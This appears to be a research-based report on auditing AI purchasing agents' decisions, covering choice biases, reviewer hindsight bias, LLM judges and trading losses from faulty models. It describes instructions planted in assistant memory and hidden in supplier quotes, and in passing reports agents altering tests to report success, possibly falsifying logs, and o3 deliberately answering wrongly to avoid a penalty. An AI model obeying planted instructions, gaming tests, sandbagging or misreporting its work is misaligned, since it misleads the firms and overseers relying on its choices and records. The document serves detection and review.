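In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out which details affect an agent's choices. The shop had eight product categories, with eight products on each page. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, randomly varying the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

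All three models favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product 4.5% of the time if it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often if it was in the middle of the top row. For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" label raised that chance to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, and a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

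Allouah and colleagues converted these effects into prices by fitting a model that gives each detail a weight in the agent's choice. The price increase that exactly cancels a detail's advantage is:

exp(weight of the detail / size of the weight on log price) − 1

For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row had a weight of 1.224 and log price a weight of −1.623. The formula gives a price increase of 113%, so a seller in the top row could roughly double its price without losing sales to the same product in the bottom row. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the increase was only 17%.

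In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of market, where the buyer's agent contacts businesses and receives offers. They gave agents three identical businesses and varied only their position in the search results or the order in which their offers arrived. Position had little effect on the leading models, but agents accepted the first offer to arrive 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. The exact percentages are uncertain because each experiment had five runs, but every model favored the first offer.

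GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column in the mock shop but treated positions almost equally in Microsoft's market, probably because it chose directly from the page in the shop but could talk to the businesses first in the market. A firm therefore can't assume that a published bias applies to its own agent. The firm also has to reproduce when each quote arrived, because supplying them all at once would hide a preference for whichever came first.

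Newer models are also influenced by names. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. They took pairs of items that met the same requirements and swapped the websites the items appeared to come from. The models chose an item 2.5 to 64.7 percentage points more often when it carried a favoured site's name.

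These preferences can lead an agent to choose a worse product. Song and colleagues compared pairs of items in ordinary search results where one item met one requirement fewer than the other. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, an agent that chose just one of the two typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. In pairs where the sites were the other way round, it did so 2% of the time.

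### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Some companies have tried to create such a preference on purpose. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites that open the visitor's AI assistant with a request already typed in. The request asks for a summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. An instruction saved in the assistant's memory can affect its answers weeks later. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 real companies, one of them a security vendor.

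Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed a purchase. In its hypothetical example of the possible damage, a finance chief clicks one of these buttons, forgets about it, and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. The assistant strongly recommends the company that planted the instruction, and the finance chief's firm signs a contract worth millions.

A replay could expose the planted instruction if the firm had saved the assistant's memory along with the quotes. The most direct test is to delete the suspicious entry and see whether the choices change. The tester could also change the supplier's name in the quotes, but must leave it unchanged in the memory. Replacing the name everywhere would make the planted instruction favour the new name, so the replays would show no difference.

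If the firm restores the quotes but starts the AI with an empty memory, it removes the evidence. The AI might then choose the recommended supplier in 30% of the replays, which would look like an ordinary close decision.

To test whether the memory caused B's 10-point advantage, the manufacturer could repeat both sets of replays without the suspicious entry. If B's quote then wins 50% of the time under either name, the advantage has disappeared. But with 400 replays per version, the change is only about 2.0 standard errors, because all four percentages are uncertain. The manufacturer would need about 800 replays of each version to be as sure of the cause as it was of the original gap.

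Reading the saved memories is quicker than a replay, and Microsoft suggests searching links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but finding an instruction doesn't prove that the assistant followed it. When Bansal and colleagues planted instructions in business descriptions, some models sent all their payments to the cheating business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost entirely ignored the instructions. A replay can show whether an instruction changed the assistant's decision, provided the assistant still works as it did then. Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours that people had reported earlier, and it continues to add protections. A replay after such a change could wrongly clear the original decision.

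### When the model knows what happened next

A newer model replaying an old decision may have memorized what happened next, as GPT-5.6 Luna had memorized past share prices. If B's bankruptcy made the news after the order, a newer model might reject B for that reason, and the firm could wrongly conclude that the original agent should have foreseen the bankruptcy. Putting B's quote under another name would stop the model from linking it to the bankruptcy, so the quote would win more often. The firm could mistake that increase for evidence of a bias against B, or the increase could hide a bias in B's favour.

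*KellyBench* (2026) tests agents by having them bet on past football matches. In one case, GPT-5.4 recalled that Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley and suggested a bet to match. The researchers found that telling agents to follow a rules-based strategy seemed to prevent them from betting on remembered results.

*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) measures such knowledge inexpensively. A model receives economic data for 258 months between 2005 and 2026, exactly as published at the time, and predicts how markets will move. Each month's data are presented with the date shown, with it hidden, and with a false date 66 months away. For each version, Jia measures how much more often the model predicts falls in crisis months, such as those of late 2008, than in calm ones. If seeing the date makes the model predict falls in crisis months more often, it is using information about the period from its training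 as well as the data provided.

Jia tested 15 models. Adding the date significantly affected all six models from the 2026 generation, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect. For one version of Qwen3.6, the date widened the gap between crisis and calm months by 19.3 percentage points. False dates also misled many models. Claude Haiku 4.5's gap was 49.5 points wider when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones, so the model was largely responding to the stated date.

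Hiding the date may leave other clues, as in the trading tests, so it's better to use a model whose training ended before the decision. Jia estimated when each model's knowledge ended by asking about past market moves and finding the last month it could recall. Of the seven models with published cutoff dates, five had estimates up to eight months before the published date, one matched it, and one was a month after it. A published date is therefore a fairly safe guide to what a model can't know, although some companies don't publish one.

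A full test cost Jia between $19 and $30 for two of the cheaper commercial models, so a firm could afford to check any model it planned to use for replays. Private contracts are much less likely than market crashes to appear in training data, but news of a supplier's bankruptcy or a jump in freight rates may well be there.

Hindsight can also enter through the case file. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) found that hospital case notes written afterwards contained extra clues to the diagnosis, even when the researchers masked the diagnosis's name. Some of those clues may have been facts a doctor could have learned at the bedside. A summary of the purchasing decision written after B failed might emphasize B's late deliveries and omit its good references. The firm should give the AI the original emails and quotes, and block live web searches.

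### Retired models and missing records

Replaying the original model avoids most of these problems, but its provider may have withdrawn it. Even a replacement with almost the same name can behave very differently. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the official release. The way a provider runs a model can matter too. When Jia ran the same Qwen3.6 model with its numbers stored more precisely, the effect of showing the date fell from 19.3 to 5.6 percentage points.

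Replaying a case with a successor model mostly tests the successor, so a firm that might need replays later should run some soon after each important decision, while the original model is still available. A firm that runs its own copy of an open model can instead save the model with its settings and replay the case later.

Re-running past cases with a successor model helps in deciding whether to adopt it. OpenAI uses unreleased models to re-run past conversations and see how the models would behave with real users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, for behaviours whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays for GPT-5.4 correctly predicted whether the behaviour would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation* reports that models don't seem able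 to tell these replays from real conversations, which is an advantage over a simulated shop that an agent may recognise as a test.

Missing records are a greater problem for agents that take many steps. If, during a replay, the agent asks A for a discount it didn't request originally, the file contains no reply. The firm can invent one, which adds a guess to the test, or restart the agent just before its final choice. Restarting is more reliable but can't reveal an earlier bias, such as never asking C for a quote.

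Replaying the case unchanged partly checks the firm's records. If the agent originally chose B but chooses it in only 2 of 400 replays, the firm may have failed to restore something that mattered. That result is a reason to look for missing files, though the original choice could also have been a rare accident.

### Biases that appear only under a rare condition

Suppose the agent favours B only on large orders, and only one order in fifty is large enough. If the firm replays 50 orders chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none will show the bias. It would need to replay 149 orders for a 95% chance of seeing the bias at least once. Replaying the disputed order itself avoids this problem, because its file should contain whatever triggered the bias.

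The tester still has to alter the right detail. If B's quotation contains a hidden instruction to choose whoever sent the document, the instruction will work just as well when the tester puts D's name on it. Copying the price and delivery terms into a plain form would remove the instruction. Some triggers depend on a combination of details, and ten details with two settings each give 1,024 versions of a case. Other triggers may be outside the file, such as the date on the computer's clock.

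OpenAI recommends its replays for behaviours that are reasonably common in real use, and targeted tests for rare but severe ones. A targeted test of a purchasing agent could use invented quotes for unusually large orders, although the agent might then recognise it as a test.

### Details that may matter after all

A supplier's name can carry useful information. If the agent knows from its training that B usually delivers on time, it may be reasonable to prefer B, and a replay that attributes B's quote to an unknown company removes that information. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), one real skincare brand competed with nine invented ones whose products were otherwise identical, and the real brand received nearly all the recommendations. That is a much stronger preference than most buyers would want, but a careful buyer might also prefer a known brand to unknown ones.

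Supplying the missing information helps separate the two explanations. Song and colleagues noticed that agents sometimes assumed a favoured shop was cheap when the listing gave no price. Adding the same price to both products reduced the favoured shop's share of choices in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Agents still chose that shop most of the time, so the missing price explained only part of the preference. The manufacturer could likewise give B and D identical delivery records and financial accounts before swapping their names.

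Replays can also test whether the agent responds to details that should matter, as Helzner proposes. An agent that ignored both names and prices would pass every name-swap test but still be a poor buyer. In one of Allouah and colleagues' tests, one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, and GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time.

Before running the replays, the firm should decide which details should be allowed to affect a choice. The order of the bids clearly should not, but a supplier's country could matter because of tariffs, and its size could matter because of capacity. If managers decide after seeing the results, someone who wants to clear the agent can usually find a plausible reason for preferring B.

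## How reviewers judge decisions once they know the result

The person at the firm who reviews whether the agent chose well usually knows how the contract ended, and this can distort the review in two ways. Hindsight bias makes a result seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the result gives no further evidence of the decision's quality. If supplier B goes bankrupt, a reviewer may believe that the agent should have predicted it. The reviewer may also think worse of the agent even if it estimated the risk correctly.

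### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the first experiments on hindsight. About 370 students at two Israeli universities read short passages about unfamiliar events, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Some estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without being told which had happened. Others made the same estimates after reading an added sentence that reported one of the outcomes, often falsely. Students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely when told it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

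The extra sentence also changed which facts seemed important to the students. The passage mentioned that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1. Someone reviewing a failed contract may likewise give B's late deliveries too much weight.

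In a second experiment, 80 students had to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) explains that people with the bias don't realise how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world. As a result, they underestimate how much they have to learn, which is a form of overconfidence.

FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one successful attempt to repeat the experiments and two failures. Chen and colleagues (2021) succeeded with 890 people, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, although combining all their comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12. The other failed attempt examined the same question about depressive symptoms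 and may belong to the same project. The size of the bias is therefore uncertain, at least for neutral stories about strangers.

### Outcome bias

The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told readers the odds, so different guesses about the odds couldn't explain different ratings. Twenty American undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched cases, a good result raised the rating by 0.70 points.

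The students saw both versions of each case, and many remembered and repeated their first answer, which probably reduced the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues avoided this in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) by showing each of 692 people only one version of the bypass case. Participants rated the decision 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had.

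That difference came from the failures. Physicians and patients scored about the same after a success, but after a death the physician scored 0.45 and the patient 0.90. Like the physician, an AI agent takes risks on someone else's behalf, so reviewers may treat its failures as harshly, though neither study tested this.

Asking reviewers to be fair is unlikely to solve the problem. In the newer study, 44 people said the outcome should not affect the rating, yet their ratings still differed by 0.64 standard deviations depending on the outcome. With so few people, the true figure could be from about 0.2 to 1.1. Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so a firm that wants its reviewers to disregard luck can't assume they share that aim.

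The result of the rejected option also affects how people judge a decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, people rated the thinking behind a gamble more highly when the alternative turned out badly. A reviewer might similarly approve of choosing company B over company A after learning that A had gone bankrupt, even if nobody could have predicted the bankruptcy.

### When the result is real evidence

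The readers in these experiments knew everything the decision maker knew, but real reviewers often don't, so the result may be a clue to what the decision maker knew or did. Baron and Hershey accept that using the result this way can be reasonable, especially when decision makers have a motive to deceive their reviewers.

Suppose the purchasing agent is supposed to check each supplier's finances but skips the check on 10% of contracts. A supplier that it has checked fails 2% of the time, and one that it hasn't checked fails 10% of the time. If B fails, the chance that the agent skipped the check is:

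(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 36%

The failure is a good reason to look at the file, although it's still more likely that the agent made the check. If B doesn't fail, the chance that the agent skipped the check falls only from 10% to 9.3%, so a good result is weak evidence that the agent made it. If the reviewer then finds reliable proof that the agent made the check and read the report correctly, the failure should no longer count against it.

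Results can also improve later decisions. If 8 of the next 100 suppliers that pass the check go bankrupt, the 2% estimate was probably too low, and the firm should make the check stricter. That doesn't mean the agent was wrong to rely on the old estimate when it was the best available.

### Language models as judges

A firm with thousands of decisions to review may use a language model to judge them. No published study appears to have tested language models for outcome bias as Baron and Hershey tested people, by giving all the odds for a business decision and changing only the result. The closest studies measure related effects.

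Jhang (2026) tested language models for hindsight bias in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Models estimated the chances of two possible consequences of each of 90 everyday situations. In separate runs, they were told that one consequence had happened and instructed to ignore that information. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the reported consequence a lower probability than when they did not know the outcome. They may have overcorrected, but Jhang could not identify the cause. Sonnet's estimates were 3.9 percentage points higher without the instruction to ignore the outcome than with it.

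These results are encouraging for a firm that can word its instructions carefully. But the situations came from a public dataset that the models may have seen in training, and estimating a probability is different from rating a decision. Jhang also cites a study by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing the outcome did shift models' judgements of medical histories.

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how ratings of the same work change when the judge learns the result. AI agents made 1,255 attempts to write a software test that would fail on a program with a known bug and pass once the bug was fixed. A language model, Qwen3 32B, rated each attempt from a record of the agent's steps. The researchers then checked the tests against the real fix, which neither the agents nor the judge had seen. The judge rated a good test above a bad one 73% of the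 time, and 83% of the time when it also knew whether the test had failed on the faulty program.

This isn't necessarily bias, since a test that passed on the faulty program couldn't have been good. But the firm already knows whether the test passed, so if it adds the judge's rating as separate evidence, it counts that result twice.

Language models also respond to details irrelevant to quality. *The Silent Judge* (2025) labelled answers as new or old. On creative writing, GPT-4o chose an answer 16 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and the other answer 1950. None of the judges mentioned the labels in their explanations.

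Judges are more useful for comparing agents than for settling a dispute over one decision. Mishler, in *Even (very) noisy LLM evaluators are useful for improving AI agents*, compared automatic scores with the true results on five tasks. In a business management task, the correlation was 0.22 for single runs and 0.50 for averages over 50 runs. Using the averages to pick the better of two agents gave the right answer 64% of the time. Averaging reduces random errors, but it won't remove a judge's preference for one agent's style.

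### Blind review

Since people find it hard to ignore a result, a firm can hide it from reviewers. In a blind review, the reviewer sees only what the agent could have known when it chose. For the contract with B, the reviewer would see the original quotes, the delivery records and the agent's instructions, but not the final cost or news of the bankruptcy. *Counsel* (2026) applies this rule to AI judges, which assess each step using only the information the agent had at that step.

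Yan and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence that blind ratings are useful. Among the 722 tests that failed on the faulty program, 42% of those with higher blind ratings were good, compared with 17% of the rest, so the rating added information beyond the visible result. But four smaller or weaker judges added nothing measurable once the researchers accounted for the result and the cost of the work. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read and how often it ran its own test, provided most of what the largest judge added. A firm should probably record these counts before paying for a judge.

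The reviewer also needs to see how the agent reached its choice. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the records of a simulated customer support desk. In some, the agent paid the correct refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, so its reply to the customer looked normal. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching faultless cases just as often, so its flags didn't distinguish faulty cases from faultless ones. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 faultless cases.

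Even that judge missed most of the false promises that Mohammadi added to replies. Because it was tested on only 100 faultless cases, its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, nearly half of its alarms could be wrong.

The choice of cases can give the result away. If a firm sends only failed contracts for review, the reviewers will soon work out that they all failed. Mixing in successful contracts of similar size avoids this, and shows whether the reviewers can tell the two groups apart from the original evidence. It also helps to use reviewers who haven't heard how the contracts turned out.

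A bad result can be legitimate evidence about what the agent knew or did, and blind review discards that evidence. To use it, the firm can have reviewers rate the decision before they learn the result, then reveal the result and ask what it suggests. A reviewer who then lowers the rating should have to name something in the file to investigate.

### Second decisions and agreement

Reviewers who see the agent's choice may look for reasons to defend or attack it. A company can instead give the same file to other buyers and ask them to choose a supplier without telling them what the agent chose. If the agent chose B and one buyer chooses A, that proves little, because reasonable people disagree. But if 60% of competent buyers would have chosen B, the chance that five independent buyers would all reject it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so five rejections would be strong evidence that B was an unusual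 choice.

That calculation fails if the buyers share a source of error. Five copies of one model may all follow the same hidden instruction in B's quotation, and five people may all rely on the same false delivery record. Mohammadi found no measurable gain from taking a majority vote of three answers from one model. A different model or a human buyer, ideally using delivery records from a separate source, is a better choice than another copy of the same model.

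Agreement between reviewers shows whether their standard is clear enough to apply consistently. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two reviewers who each approve 90% of decisions at random will agree 82% of the time. If they actually agree 88% of the time, that is only a third of the possible improvement over chance. Reviewers should rate the cases separately before discussing them because, as Helzner points out, a committee's verdict may be a compromise.

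How often a language model agrees with people depends on what it can inspect. The survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025) cites a comparison in which a judge working as an agent differed from the majority of human reviewers 0.3% of the time, while a single language model differed 31% of the time. Neither figure shows that the human majority was right. Reviewers who all know that B went bankrupt may agree perfectly because they share an outcome bias.

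### The business judgment rule

American courts have long examined how directors made a decision, and usually not whether it was right. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors were informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, stated the rule this way in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Shareholders can overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the directors had a conflict of interest or were grossly negligent in informing themselves.

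Courts can fault directors for a profitable decision if they made it carelessly. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for $55 a share, nearly 50% above the market price. They decided at a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study and without reading the agreement, and the court held that they were grossly negligent. When Citigroup's shareholders sued over huge losses on risky mortgages, a Delaware court dismissed most of the claims in 2009, reasoning that judges can hardly tell in hindsight whether directors weighed a risk properly.

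Courts give other reasons for the business judgment rule besides hindsight. Judges are not business experts, and shareholders who own many companies usually want each of them to take worthwhile risks. Directors who had to pay for losses caused by bad luck would be too cautious.

Critics disagree about whether the business judgment rule protects directors too much or too little. The legal scholar Daniel Fischel called the Trans Union decision one of the worst in corporate law. Some object that the decision may lead directors to buy expert reports mainly to look careful. Others object that the rule excuses careless directors, who face even less risk now that Delaware lets companies exempt them from damages for carelessness. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani (1994) compared directors with doctors, who have no equivalent protection from hindsight in malpractice cases.

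The rule doesn't directly protect an AI agent's choice of supplier. Delaware requires directors to be human, so a court would more likely examine the board's decision to delegate and its supervision of the agent. Since the *Caremark* case (1996), directors have had to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them. Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on employees and carefully chosen experts, but it is unsettled how far this covers advice from software. In *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law*, Christopher Bruner doubts that AI will replace directors but thinks courts might eventually expect boards to use it for monitoring.

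A firm reviewing an AI agent's decisions can borrow the business judgment rule's focus on process, but it has less reason to presume good faith. Someone may have tampered with the agent, and strict review won't make software avoid worthwhile risks out of fear, as it might with directors. The firm can also inspect far more of the agent's work than a court can see of a board's.

### How far to trust the agent's record

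All of this requires a record of what the agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that final results alone can't show whether an agent is capable or safe. It cites agents that found the answers to a test online, and others that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. Logs can also show that an agent did better than its score suggests. In a simulated airline service desk, the researchers found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused the benchmark to understate the agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

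Kirgis and colleagues do not claim that logs are sufficient. Even reconstructing what an agent saw can be difficult, because its instructions may come from the firm, the software around the model and the model's provider. A log that omits any of these could make a tampered agent look as if it had made an honest mistake.

Some agents have altered the code that tested them to make it report success, so an agent might also falsify a log it writes. People can interfere too, and internal review at Two Sigma failed to keep altered models out of live trading. The firm should therefore keep its independent records where neither the agent nor its operators can change them.

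Suppose an agent that skipped the financial check would falsely record it half the time, while an agent that made the check would always record it. After B's failure, the chance that the agent had skipped the check was 36%. A record of the check lowers this to 22%. A receipt from the credit agency that supplied the report would be much better evidence.

The agent's stated reasons need even more caution. Kirgis and colleagues value them because a model's intentions often appear in its reasoning before it acts. OpenAI's o3, for example, wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty. Such admissions are strong evidence of bad intent, as are the plans to mislead suppliers in the simulated shops. But an innocent explanation does little to show that a choice was sound. The judges in *The Silent Judge* never mentioned the labels that swayed them, and in the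 loan tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4 seldom mentioned religion when religion had changed its decision.

A corrupted agent's explanation may even be true. If hidden text in B's quotation caused the agent to choose B, the agent could still write that B had offered the lowest price. A reviewer could confirm the price and approve the choice without finding the real cause. *GroundEval* (2026) scores only an agent's observable actions, such as which records it opened, instead of relying on its explanations. A program could check whether the purchasing agent opened all three quotes and B's accounts before signing.

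AI reviewers may depend on the agent's explanation without anyone noticing. When Yan and colleagues removed the raw output of the agents' tools and left only the agents' account, the largest judge's accuracy didn't measurably change, so it may have been relying on that account even when it had the tool output. A firm can test for this by removing the explanation and seeing whether the ratings change.

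The firm should decide what it wants to find in its logs before choosing how to search them, as *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends. For rare, serious incidents, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues advise a search that misses as few as possible, because people can check the few flagged cases by hand. The same approach would suit a search for hidden instructions in suppliers' quotes.

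## Trading losses traced to faulty or altered models

In a few cases, investigators have found the broken code or altered setting behind a long run of decisions. These cases show how visible a known fault was in the results and how a firm can calculate what it cost. The best-documented cases are in finance, where regulators can demand records and publish their findings.

None of the four systems below was an AI agent built on a language model. Three had a known fault. The fourth, Zillow Offers, lost hundreds of millions of dollars on houses, but no regulator traced the loss to a fault in its software.

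| Case | What went wrong | Time before the firm noticed | Estimated loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AXA Rosenberg | A coding error disabled part of the risk controls | About 26 months | $217 million |
| Two Sigma | An employee altered 14 live models | Up to 21 months | $165 million for some clients, with larger gains for others |
| Knight Capital | One server still had old code | Minutes | Over $460 million |
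| Zillow Offers | The firm paid more for houses than it expected to get back | Unclear | $304 million written off in one quarter |

### AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg, a Californian investment firm, used a computer model that chose stocks largely without human involvement. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011) describes the model's three parts. One estimated how attractive each stock was. Another estimated each stock's risks, including "common factor" risks that affect many stocks at once, such as a slump in the oil industry. The third, the optimiser, weighed the two estimates and recommended a portfolio.

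In April 2007 the firm began using a new version of the risk part. Some of its components sent decimals to the optimiser and others sent percentages, but the two programmers who linked the parts left out the conversion. A risk of 5% sent as 0.05 would count as 0.05%, a hundredth of its true size. The optimiser therefore gave common factor risks almost no weight. The firm's simulations before the launch did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' code.

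Clients complained that their portfolios were doing badly and held too much of certain industries. The firm blamed market volatility, which was believable during the financial crisis of 2008. The loss was also small compared with the firm's assets, which were about $70 billion at the end of 2009 according to Stempel's *AXA Rosenberg Settles Coding Lawsuit for $65 Million*. If the affected portfolios were of average size, the error cost them about 0.3% a year. With a tracking error of 5%, detecting a loss of that size from one portfolio's returns would take more than 2,000 years by the earlier formula.

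The complaints about industries were better evidence, because a portfolio's holdings can be checked without waiting for returns. Because of these complaints, a team in London started testing the model in early 2009. In June, before that team had found the cause, an employee in California noticed that a new version of the risk model gave unexpectedly different results from the one in use, and traced the difference to the missing conversion.

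The SEC (2011) charged that Barr Rosenberg, the co-founder who had created the model, told staff to keep quiet about the error and not to fix it immediately. He settled the charges without admitting or denying them. In September the firm's investment committee approved a change that corrected the error, but some members didn't know the error existed. Anyone who later read only the committee's decision could have taken it for a routine improvement. In October, Rosenberg told the board that he was not aware of significant mistakes in the model. The chief executive learned of the error in November. The firm told the SEC at the end of March 2010, on the day that examiners arrived at its offices, and told clients on 15 April.

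### How Cornerstone estimated the loss

AXA Rosenberg hired Cornerstone Research, a firm of economic analysts, to work out how much it owed each client. For every month in which the error affected an account, Cornerstone:

1. estimated how much extra exposure to each common factor the error might have caused;
2. estimated what those extra exposures did to that month's return, and applied the result to the money invested;
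3. assumed that each monthly amount would have stayed invested until the end of the error period.

Suppose the error left a $10 million account with an extra 5% of its money in banks. If banks do 8 percentage points worse than the investments they displaced, the account loses 0.4%, or $40,000. The next month the account returns 3%, so the missing $40,000 would have grown to $41,200. If banks do 2 points better that month, the extra exposure earns back about $10,000, leaving a loss of about $31,200 after two months.

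The method uses the logic of factor regression but applies it only to the exposure the error added. This separates the error's effect from the general fall in the market, which comparing returns alone could not do. Luck still affects the size of the loss, because the same faulty code would have made the client money if banks had done well in both months.

Cornerstone found losses in 608 of the 1,421 portfolios, totaling $216,806,864. That figure is given to the dollar, but it is based on estimated exposures. AXA Rosenberg called the analysis objective. A public pension fund in Guam disagreed and called the payment "wholly insufficient" in a lawsuit quoted by Charette in *IEEE Spectrum*. AXA Rosenberg later agreed to pay investors another $65 million. Because that sum was negotiated, it doesn't show how far Cornerstone's estimate was from the actual losses.

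The firm corrected the error in American portfolios in September 2009 and in the others by early November, so clients kept losing money for months after the discovery. Its assets had fallen to $29 billion by June 2011, partly because the error led clients to leave.

### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, combines the forecasts of many models to decide what to buy and sell. In early 2025 the firm agreed to pay $90 million in penalties to settle a case over its controls. In September 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged an employee, Jian Wu, with fraud, and the case against him has not been settled.

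In the settlement, the SEC found that a Two Sigma employee had made unauthorised changes to 14 live models between November 2021 and August 2023. The changes led the firm to make trades it would not otherwise have made, which gained some funds and accounts more than $400 million and lost others about $165 million. Two Sigma repaid the losses. A Bloomberg report in ThinkAdvisor adds that staff had warned the firm about many employees having free access to a database of model parameters, the numbers that control how a model behaves. The firm took four years to deal with the warning. According to Caixin Global (2025), the weaknesses lasted from early 2019 to late 2023.

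Two Sigma wanted each new model to add forecasts that its existing models didn't make. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that its employee Wu secretly changed his models so that they effectively copied the forecasts of others, while telling the firm that they were unique. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that he also tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release.

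A copied forecast can do harm even if the original is good. Suppose two models' errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. Averaging their forecasts cuts the standard deviation of the error by 29%, so a firm can reasonably place a larger bet. If the second model copies the first, averaging removes no error. A firm that doesn't know about the copying will bet too much on one forecast, and its clients will gain or lose more than it intended.

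Returns gave the firm little reason to suspect Wu, since the gains were more than twice the losses. His pay rose from $2.8 million for 2021 to $23.5 million for 2022. The West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025) reports gains of $450 million, some of them in funds in which Two Sigma's own employees invest, and losses of $170 million. Both figures are slightly higher than the SEC's. On either set of figures, a manager who looked only at the firm's total profit would have concluded that the altered models were a success.

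In 2023, employees noticed that forecasts from Wu's models were more closely correlated with those from other models than expected, as Stempel reported for Reuters, and the firm began an investigation. A check of the parameter database then revealed the changes. Authorities say Wu made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

Correlated forecasts are much easier to detect than a small loss. If two unrelated models forecast the returns of 1,000 stocks, the correlation between their forecasts on a given day should have a standard error of about 0.03, so a correlation of 0.5 would be obvious that day. Forecasts for similar stocks tend to move together, which makes the true standard error larger, but a firm could still find a near-copy within days if it compared the forecasts after release as well as before.

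Wu has denied responsibility for the losses. In a December 2023 court filing, he blamed them on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said that researchers commonly changed their own models without approval. If such changes were common, an unapproved change would be weak evidence of bad intent, because many honest researchers would have made one too. The alleged attempt to hide the changes would be stronger evidence.

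The charges remain allegations. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive in September 2025, and Caixin Global says he reportedly returned to China in 2023. No arrest, trial or plea appears to have been made public since. When he was charged, Two Sigma had cancelled $8 million of his performance grants but had not recovered $17.8 million in cash bonuses.

### Re-running a model to calculate a loss

The SEC's announcement of the charges against Wu includes no explanation of how the $165 million was calculated. A firm that has kept its approved models can calculate such a loss by re-running them. It restores the approved code and parameters, supplies the data available on each day, and records the trades the unaltered model would have made. It then values those trades and the actual trades at market prices, subtracts trading costs, and compares the results for each client. The same records can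 be used to replay a past case with altered inputs, which tests what influenced the choice instead of measuring the loss.

Both versions face the same market, so a crash that hit them equally cancels out of the comparison. Cornerstone's method for AXA Rosenberg has the same advantage. As the SEC describes it, the method estimates the extra exposures without reconstructing each trade. This requires fewer records and less computing, but it misses any effect of the error that the chosen factors don't capture.

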